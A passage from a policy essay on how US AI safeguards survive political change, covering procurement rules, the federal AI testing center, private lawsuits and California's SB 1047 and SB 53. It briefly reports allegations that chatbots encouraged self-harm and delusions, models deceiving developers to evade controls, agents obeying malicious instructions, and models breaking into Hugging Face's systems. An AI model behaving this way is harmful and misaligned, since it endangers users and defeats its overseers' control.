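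The courts have split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the measures before her court. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the judge left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing its position. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work. Lawyers in Law360 then advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

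Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to. Even a complete victory would not make the department buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Other vendors can see that they may lose contracts and spend years in court if they refuse the department's terms, and may win the business Anthropic lost if they accept them.

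### Which purchasing rules are durable

Individual contracts offer the least protection. They may outlast a policy change, but the government can generally end federal contracts for its own convenience, and the Defense Department ended Anthropic's within weeks of the dispute. Contracting officers provide continuity, but their job is to insert whatever clause the current rules require, so they can spread a demand for fewer safeguards as efficiently as a demand for more.

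A budget office memo covers far more contracts but is almost as easy to withdraw. M-24-10 lasted about a year and M-24-18 just over six months. Young's memo stated that it created no rights for contractors or the public, so neither had an obvious way to challenge its withdrawal in court.

The acquisition regulation is harder to amend, but a clause in it can fall out of use if the authority behind it is revoked. The regulation contained an equal-opportunity clause based on Executive Order 11246. In February 2025, less than a month after the order was revoked, federal procurement officials let civilian agencies stop using the clause through a "deviation," a departure from the regulation that does not require the usual rulemaking. In April, Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation that would keep only provisions required by statute or otherwise essential to purchasing.

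Statutes have held up better. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires contractors to take affirmative action for people with disabilities, and a 1974 law does the same for certain veterans. One Labor Department office enforced both these duties and Executive Order 11246, often against the same companies. Trump could revoke the order on his own, but the two statutory duties remained. His administration could still weaken them, and in 2025 it proposed loosening the disability rules and closing the office.

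For AI, a statute would need to specify the safeguards. The Advancing American AI Act requires the budget office to issue guidance on AI contracts but leaves most of the content to whoever runs the office, which is why the office still issued guidance in 2025 but dropped the red-teaming terms. A law could require vendors to report serious incidents and share safety test results, and let agencies decide how. Congress would also have to decide whether to cover national security systems, which both the 2024 and 2025 purchasing memos exempted. A law that exempted these systems would miss some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

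## The case for a permanent government testing staff

A law that made vendors share their safety test results would do little good if nobody in government could understand them. Private auditors could do this work, but a public staff might also help keep the rules in force. Officials who have spent years learning to test AI models have careers tied to the task, and a new administration that dismissed them would need a long time to replace their expertise. The US government has had a small staff like this since 2024. It kept working after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which makes it the best American evidence for the argument.

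### Skills, data and contacts

Social Security's administrators defended their program before it had many recipients, but a chemistry laboratory is a closer precedent for AI testing. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that a few federal agencies a century ago won powers politicians had not planned to give them because they had a reputation for doing something nobody else could do. They also had supporters in so many different groups that politicians found it politically risky to overrule them.

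One example was the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry under Harvey Wiley. It tested foods for adulterants, and from 1902 it fed preservatives to young volunteers whom reporters called the "Poison Squad." Wiley took the findings to women's clubs, state food chemists and manufacturers who were losing sales to adulterated products. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 gave the bureau the job of examining samples for violations.

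AI testers could build similar advantages. They learn how to draw out dangerous abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. They can compare unreleased models from several companies, which no competitor can do, and they know whom to call when something goes wrong. But unlike Wiley, who could publicize his results, officials who test unreleased models usually have to keep the companies' secrets. The companies they test would also often pay them far more, an alternative that Social Security's officials lacked. If their office is under threat, testers may take those jobs instead of fighting for it.

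### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had helped develop the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The institute started with a budget of $10 million, and by December 2024 its consortium of outside partners had more than 280 members, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

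The institute could not demand access to anyone's model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had together examined a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In October 2024 both companies also joined more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits in a letter asking congressional leaders to authorize the institute in law by the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Committees in both chambers had already approved bills to authorize it, but neither became law.

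The institute was therefore still easy to close when Trump took office. Kelly left in early February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Recently hired federal workers have weaker protection against dismissal, and because the institute was so new, cuts on that scale could have removed much of its staff. NIST dismissed far fewer people, and the institute kept working.

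In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* nevertheless welcomed the change. The group pointed out that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term, and asked Congress to give the center enough money and authority.

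The second renaming came after Trump decided in September 2026 that AI should officially be called "super intelligence," a decision reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The center at the end of 2026

The center still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Under the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is the industry's main contact in government for testing. It arranges voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical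 weapons." It also assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

The center has published assessments of at least three Chinese models in 2026. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai. In July it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute. NIST reports that the center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI service, which gives it a second client inside the government.

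In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still publishes guidance. In October it issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and in November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. This guidance is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it whether any particular model is dangerous.

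The center has no permanent head. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

White House officials have gained more control over the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president might bring the center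 more money and attention, but critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

### Why it survived when the order did not

The simplest explanation for the institute's survival is that closing it required a separate decision. It was an office within NIST, which had its own statute and budget, so cancelling the order did not abolish it. But the threatened layoffs show that its survival was not guaranteed, so it helps to compare it with the reporting rule, which did not last.

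| | Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | Low | About $10 million a year |
| National security purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Could a developer refuse? | No | Yes |
| What a developer gained | Very little | Government testers' help in finding dangerous flaws |
| Outcome | Ended in January 2025 | Survived under new names |

Collecting reports from a few companies was also cheap, so low cost cannot explain the difference. The institute's low cost probably made it a poor target for budget cuts, but its staff were still included in the proposed layoffs.

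The national security explanation has more support. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that alarmed American officials, and the center later gave the administration evidence against DeepSeek's products. In a September 2025 evaluation, it found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. However, the reporting rule did not survive even though it also served national security.

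The new name came about four months after the layoff reports, so it can't explain how the institute survived its most dangerous period. It may have helped afterward by letting Trump's officials treat the center as their own.

The clearest difference is that developers could refuse to work with the institute, and those that cooperated got something in return. OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to make it permanent three months before Trump took office, and by August 2026 OpenAI had again asked policymakers for more money and support for the center. The companies had no reason to want it closed, and an administration eager to please the industry would have gained little by closing it, though nobody has shown that companies persuaded the administration to spare it in early 2025.

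The staff are a less convincing explanation for the institute's survival. Their skills made it worth keeping, but the visible campaigning came from companies, advocacy groups and legislators.

### Britain and the states

Britain also created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without passing a law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as part of the government's response to ChatGPT, alongside the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers chose to monitor the risks of frontier AI without regulating its development.

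The British institute also survived a change of governing party, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government dropped "safety" from the name even though it liked the institute, four months before the Trump administration dropped the word from the name of the American one.

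The British institute has roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison, so it also shows that a testing body does not have to be tiny to last. But it has had an easier time because Labour never campaigned against it. Despite its money and reputation, it has not yet gained the legal powers that Wiley's bureau won. Labour promised to regulate frontier development but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems.

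American states have little that compares with either institute. Most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate the AI products on sale in their states, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers, but the office would mainly review what companies disclose. The Asterisk essay proposes that Congress fund a network of experts at the Federal Trade Commission to help state officials and courts. According to the essay, this would probably be politically possible only with a Democratic president and Democratic control of at least one chamber.

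### Keeping the office but losing the task

An agency can survive by giving up the work that justified it. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The center's current mission includes protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits poorly with defending safeguards.

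Much of the original task remains, however. Hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons were also central concerns of the Biden-era institute, and testing for uplift is one of the main ways to measure those risks. The clearest loss is the work on fairness. The mission statement also does not mention models escaping human control, although October's guidance on incidents in training and testing covers a closely related problem.

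The end of public reports on models is more serious. Wiley gained allies by showing people what was in their food. If the center shares its findings only with developers and the White House, legislators, insurers and voters cannot tell what they would lose if the testing stopped.

### Depending on the companies it tests

The center's ties to developers protect it politically but also give developers influence over it. A company that dislikes the results can end a voluntary agreement, and a tester who hopes to work for that company may hesitate to offend it. The Associated Press compares AI testing with federal crash tests, in which researchers study the damage, publish the data and set national standards. The highway safety agency buys its test cars from dealers, so it does not need a carmaker's permission to test them.

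The center can test some models in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This may partly explain why so much of the center's published work is about Chinese products. But it needs an American developer's cooperation to examine a closed model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

Agreements with several developers reduce the center's dependence on any one of them, and a bigger budget would help it keep staff. A legal right to see the models would be more effective than either. But the center could then lose the industry support that has helped protect it, since developers like a testing body partly because it cannot make them do anything.

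### Bills to put the center into law

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in statute. The committee's text names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set it up. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

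Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included the center in a broader draft that month, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Trahan's office, describes a center with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary and a mandate to write voluntary guidelines and standards. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which may be part of why the companies support a permanent center.

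Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let its Under Secretary for AI Security make binding rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Developers would also have to tell the Under Secretary about incidents such as stolen model weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Yet the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions, as a critic noted in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Under Secretary would need experienced testers almost immediately, and the existing center would be an obvious place to find them.

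Asterisk argues that expertise established in statute is more likely to outlast an administration, and recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. But its statute did not keep that office open. Congress passed the law creating it in 1972 and never repealed it, but in 1995 a new Republican majority, which wanted to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding the office. Although members of both parties had used its reports, few people outside Congress had much to lose when it closed.

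## The case for letting injured people sue

A private right of action lets injured people, and not only officials, sue to enforce a law. If an AI safeguard included one, a president who disliked the law could not stop injured people from enforcing it, and they and their lawyers would stand to lose if legislators repealed it. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its money, but these lawsuits would not need an appropriation, because plaintiffs' lawyers pay for them in the hope of collecting from the defendant.

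### How lawsuits support a body of lawyers

Few people can afford to pay a lawyer by the hour to sue a large company. Most plaintiffs' lawyers instead take a share of any winnings, often about a third, and get nothing if they lose. This works for a death or a serious injury, but not for a loss of a few hundred dollars.

Legislators can make smaller claims worth bringing. They can set a minimum payment for each violation, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove how much it harmed them, or make losing defendants pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, also help. A lawyer would rarely file a single $1,000 claim, but 100,000 such claims together are worth $100 million.

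These rules can create a legal specialty. A 1964 law let workers sue over job discrimination, but Congress did not let them seek compensatory and punitive damages under it until 1991. *Why We Need Plaintiffs' Lawyers* credits that change with making it possible for lawyers to earn a living from civil rights cases. Those lawyers have a financial stake in the law as well as any commitment they feel to it.

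### Why Congress relies on private suits

Private parties bring over 95 percent of the lawsuits that enforce federal statutes, according to *Legislating for Litigation*. The political scientist Sean Farhang, in *The Litigation State*, argues that Congress built this system deliberately, partly to have its laws enforced even when presidents resisted. A president can tell an agency to stop enforcing a law but has no such authority over private plaintiffs.

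The timing supports this explanation. Burbank and Farhang (2014) report in *Litigation Reform* that private suits under federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. Different parties controlled Congress and the presidency 21 percent of the time from 1901 to 1968, but 81 percent of the time from 1969 to 2000, usually with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

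Ronald Reagan's administration saw private suits as an obstacle to deregulation. It drafted a bill to cap the legal fees that courts awarded to people who successfully sued the government under any of more than 100 statutes. The cap was initially $53 an hour. A White House budget official warned in 1983 that "the entire legal profession is becoming increasingly dependent" on fees from such laws.

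The bill died in a Republican-controlled Senate committee. Attorney General William French Smith had worried that opponents would portray the administration as hostile to rights. The fee rules had also created defenders inside the president's own coalition. Small businesses, which the White House expected to support the bill, were angry because a 1980 law let them collect fees when they beat federal regulators in court.

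Later attempts to limit lawsuits did little better. Burbank and Farhang found 503 bills from 1973 to 2010 that would have made federal suits less rewarding or harder to bring. Republicans secured three important laws, on securities fraud, prisoners' suits and class actions, and eight much narrower measures.

The Supreme Court cut back private enforcement much more successfully than legislators did. Five justices can change the law without facing voters, and a technical ruling on fees or arbitration rarely provokes as much opposition as a bill. In 2011, for example, the Court let companies use arbitration clauses to block class actions. *Why the Court Succeeded*, a chapter from Burbank and Farhang's later book, cautions that the practical effect of such decisions is hard to measure. But organized lawyers are clearly less able to protect private enforcement from judges than from legislators.

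### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and legislators worried what would happen to the prints. The act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Its section on lawsuits, *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a plaintiff recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if they are higher. A company that loses also pays the plaintiff's legal fees.

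Hardly anyone used the law for its first seven years. In 2015, lawyers began suing Facebook and other companies that identified faces in photographs. They later sued employers whose workers clocked in by fingerprint.

Three rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made these cases more valuable. In 2019 it allowed a suit against an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without a parent's consent. Plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of the decision. In February 2023 the court gave people five years to sue. Two weeks later, it ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that a company broke the law every time it scanned a finger without consent.

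A worker who clocked in and out on 250 days a year would have 500 scans. At $1,000 per scan, that worker could claim $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court said that judges could award less and suggested that legislators clarify the law.

Actual settlements were much smaller. Facebook paid $650 million and Google $100 million. A jury verdict against the railroad BNSF came to $228 million in 2022, but the company settled for $75 million.

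In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover at most once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data by the same method, and at most once if the company repeatedly passes that data to the same recipient. The worker's $2.5 million collection claim would fall to $1,000 if the violation was negligent.

The history shows both self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback. Once the suits became profitable, law firms specialized in them and had a reason to protect the act. In 2016 legislators shelved a proposal to exempt scans made from photographs. In 2024, after years of complaints from employers, they kept the right to sue, the amounts per violation and the fee awards. But the prospect of ruinous damages strengthened the opposition enough that a Democratic legislature and governor removed the act's most expensive feature. It is hard to tell how much of the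 act's survival is due to lawyers, since civil liberties groups and much of the public also supported biometric privacy.

Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's 2009 biometric law, and none did until 2022. That first case, against Facebook's parent company Meta, produced a $1.4 billion settlement, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. Officials can win more than private lawyers, but the people a law protects have to wait until an official chooses to enforce it.

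### Who can enforce AI laws

The main state laws on frontier AI leave enforcement of their safety duties to officials.

| Measure | Who enforces its main duties | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Attorney general | No |
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Attorney general | No, but employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers |
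| New York RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Attorney general | No, the act expressly rules it out |
| Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024 | Attorney general | No, the law expressly rules it out |
| California SB 243, signed in 2025 | Injured people | Yes, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher, plus legal fees |

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, among other things, to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. The $1,000 minimum matches the Illinois law, but plaintiffs must have suffered an actual injury, so they can't sue only because a company broke a rule. The bill does not define how to count violations over months of conversation, so California courts could face a version of the White Castle problem.

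Farhang's theory may help explain the other four measures. California Democrats controlled both the legislature and the attorney general's office, so they had little reason to expect the office to ignore a law they had passed. Business opposition is another likely reason for leaving out private suits. Companies often object more to these suits than to the duties themselves, so sponsors can make a bill easier to pass by omitting the suits. But the sponsors also lose the lawyers who might later defend the law.

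Even if a safety statute creates no private right of action, injured people can still sue developers under older state law for negligence or defective products. They may also be able to cite a developer's breach of the statute as evidence of carelessness. Most of the current chatbot cases rely on the older law.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle it and several similar cases. The settlements avoided a trial but left no appellate ruling on whether a chatbot developer is liable for a user's suicide.

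OpenAI faces many more cases. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated a first group of lawsuits from around California so one court could handle their shared legal questions and evidence. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases and noted that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected to combining them. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* identifies the product as GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

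The number of cases keeps growing. In mid-October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped file a dozen complaints, filed four more with other lawyers. The group says that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). When KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported on the proceedings in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families suing OpenAI did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

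Eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, also sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on October 14, four months after Florida did. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of falsely presenting its products as safe, especially to parents. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

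These cases connect ordinary consumer law with frontier safety. When a developer publishes a safety promise, lawyers can compare it with the developer's conduct, which makes disclosure laws more useful to plaintiffs. Developers may respond by promising less. The state suits also suggest that officials may act even when private plaintiffs are already suing, although a new attorney general can drop a case that a grieving family would continue.

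### Trial lawyers in Congress

Plaintiffs' lawyers already have a national lobby, the American Association for Justice (AAJ). In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put in a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes AAJ's objection that the ban would block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured, defrauded or discriminated against. AAJ's chief executive wrote that July that the group was working to remove the ban (Lipsen 2025, *The House version of the “big, beautiful bill” would block consumer protections*). The Senate struck it from the bill, but governors, attorneys general, state legislators and many advocacy groups had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much AAJ contributed.

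On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills on children's online safety and privacy, one of them about chatbots. All three would protect most families' right to sue and preserve stronger state laws, according to Lipsen's *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* (2026). Lipsen credits parents with leading the campaign. Politicians find it harder to dismiss bereaved parents than lawyers seeking fees. Garcia had also supported SB 243 in California.

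Trial lawyers defend the right to sue, and their association, AAJ, has also defended an incident-reporting rule. In June 2026 it opposed a federal proposal to collect less information about driverless cars and their crashes. Lawyers can use such reports to find and prove cases, so they have a reason to want AI developers to report accidents publicly.

The White House's March 2026 proposal for a national AI law would shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In October Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Third parties include people who never used the product. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* also lists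 the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Democrats introduced in 2025 and which would let people sue if an algorithm violated their rights.

Party positions on lawsuits are less fixed than these proposals suggest. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang, 2021) studied bills from 1989 to 2018 and found that Republicans increasingly supported private suits for causes such as gun rights, religion and opposition to abortion, but remained much more hostile to suits that enforced business regulation. Chatbot laws could fall into either category, depending on whether Republicans see them as protecting children or regulating technology companies.

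### The cost to business

Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce argue that private rights of action encourage lawyers to look for technical violations and demand settlements. A company may pay even when it expects to win, because a trial is expensive and an unlikely loss could bankrupt it. Large developers can absorb these costs more easily than startups. Judges and juries in different states may also interpret the same duty differently, making it hard for companies to know what compliance requires.

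The Illinois cases give this objection considerable support. Many involved time clocks, and workers often did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused their data. Facebook's settlement paid most claimants a few hundred dollars each, while their lawyers received $97.5 million. Sony would not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the toy recognizes faces. In *Valuing the Deep State Part VIII*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes the broader criticism that private litigants use courts to keep changing what regulation requires.

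Legislators can reduce these costs by requiring an actual injury, as SB 243 does, or by limiting how many times one person can recover. Either change would make the law less expensive to obey and give its opponents less reason to organize, but it would also leave lawyers with fewer cases and less reason to defend the law. Illinois seems to have found a tolerable compromise, but only after employers spent years fighting claims that could have ruined them.

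### Catastrophic risks and missing plaintiffs

Private suits work best when the plaintiff can identify an injury and show who caused it. Even the chatbot cases, which have identifiable victims and records of their conversations, raise hard questions about cause. In another Florida case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

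Proof would be harder after a biological attack. Victims might have to identify the model the attackers used, show that the attackers could not have found the information elsewhere, and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. Even if the victims won, the developer might not have enough money or insurance to pay them.

Before a catastrophe, there may be nobody to bring a case. A developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities puts millions of people at slightly greater risk but may injure none of them. Setting a minimum payment for each violation might not solve this. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists could not seek damages in federal court, because the bureau had not sent those reports to anyone. State courts can be more open to such suits, as in Illinois, but a legislature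 would still have to decide which of those millions could sue over a missing test.

Near misses sometimes have victims. Hugging Face could identify the models that broke into its systems and might have been able to claim the cost of repairs. But the claim would cover only the damage from this incident, not the much greater damage that a similar failure could cause.

Whistleblowers could bring some cases before anyone is hurt. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. It already covers AI vendors that lie to get paid by an agency. Congress could offer a similar reward to employees who prove that a developer falsified its safety tests, even if the developer had no federal contract. That would give plaintiffs' lawyers a financial interest in the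 testing rules, but only if the law required tests and falsification could be detected.

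## The case for accepting weaker rules that last longer

Whistleblower rewards, private lawsuits and compulsory audits would each give somebody a stake in an AI law, but would also give developers more reason to fight it. Legislators could leave them out at first and pass a modest law that most developers would tolerate. Developers would then hire compliance staff and get used to reporting, officials would learn what to ask for, and both might come to trust the process enough to accept stricter rules later.

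Legislators who take this approach accept a law that requires less and punishes violations less heavily, in the hope that it will last longer. The weaker law prevents less harm in the meantime. California's legislature has passed both kinds of bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed a much weaker successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

### Starting small in climate policy

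Climate researchers call this approach policy sequencing. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner argued that governments should support clean technology first and charge heavily for carbon emissions later, once clean alternatives were cheaper and had companies supporting them. *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), by Michael Pahle, Meckling and colleagues, describes four obstacles to strict climate policy: its cost, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the worry that other countries will not do their share. An early policy helps only if it reduces at least one of these obstacles, so a weak rule is not automatically a good first step.

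Sequencing worked for California's renewable electricity standard. In 2002 the state told utilities to get 20 percent of their power from renewable sources by 2017. Utilities signed long-term contracts with wind and solar companies, which gave those companies income that depended on state policy. Legislators moved the deadline up to 2010, then raised the target to 33 percent by 2020, 50 percent by 2030 and, in 2018, 60 percent by 2030. Solar power became much cheaper over the same period, though probably more because of German subsidies and Chinese factories than because of California. In 2010 oil refiners paid for a ballot measure to suspend the state's main climate law. Clean-energy investors helped pay for the opposing campaign, and about 62 percent of voters rejected the measure.

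A disclosure law for AI developers does not pay anybody in this way, so its supporters rely more on what officials will learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma," in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. Required disclosures are supposed to show them which risks are serious and which precautions help. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure could strengthen institutions, but it would do much less to create an AI equivalent of the solar companies.

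### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers that pass 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Follow a safety protocol from before training begins; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
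| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Liability | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | No standard of care; developers answer for missing or false disclosures and for breaking their own framework |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
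| AI companies | Anthropic cautiously favorable after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Anthropic in favor |
| Other supporters | AI safety groups, some unions and prominent AI researchers | AI safety groups, the state labor federation, the University of California |
| Business groups | Opposed | Some opposed, others opposed unless amended |

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in the penalties. For a model with computing costs of $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, however large the model is. That cap equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

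The change in liability matters less than it appears to. Kohler and Klaus point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would mainly have spelled out what reasonable care meant and let the state sue a company that refused to test a model. Without the bill, a court will usually judge a developer's precautions only after somebody has been hurt.

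SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what the sponsors gave up to satisfy opponents. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. It also protected contractors who reported dangers. The final law protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticizes this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

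These concessions did not win over the California Chamber of Commerce or TechNet, a technology trade group. Together with another trade group, they still objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations. But they thanked the bill's author for the changes, and the governor signed the bill.

The law does require reports that could help legislators tighten it later. Every year from 2027, the emergency services office must report to the legislature on safety incidents, the attorney general on whistleblower complaints, and the technology department on whether the law covers the right companies. But a legislator would still have to introduce a bill and get it past the same trade associations.

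SB 53 also offers a benefit to a potential defender, the University of California, which was among the bill's registered supporters. The law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research that would go to the university if possible. The university would have more to defend if the state built the cluster, which depends on future funding.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

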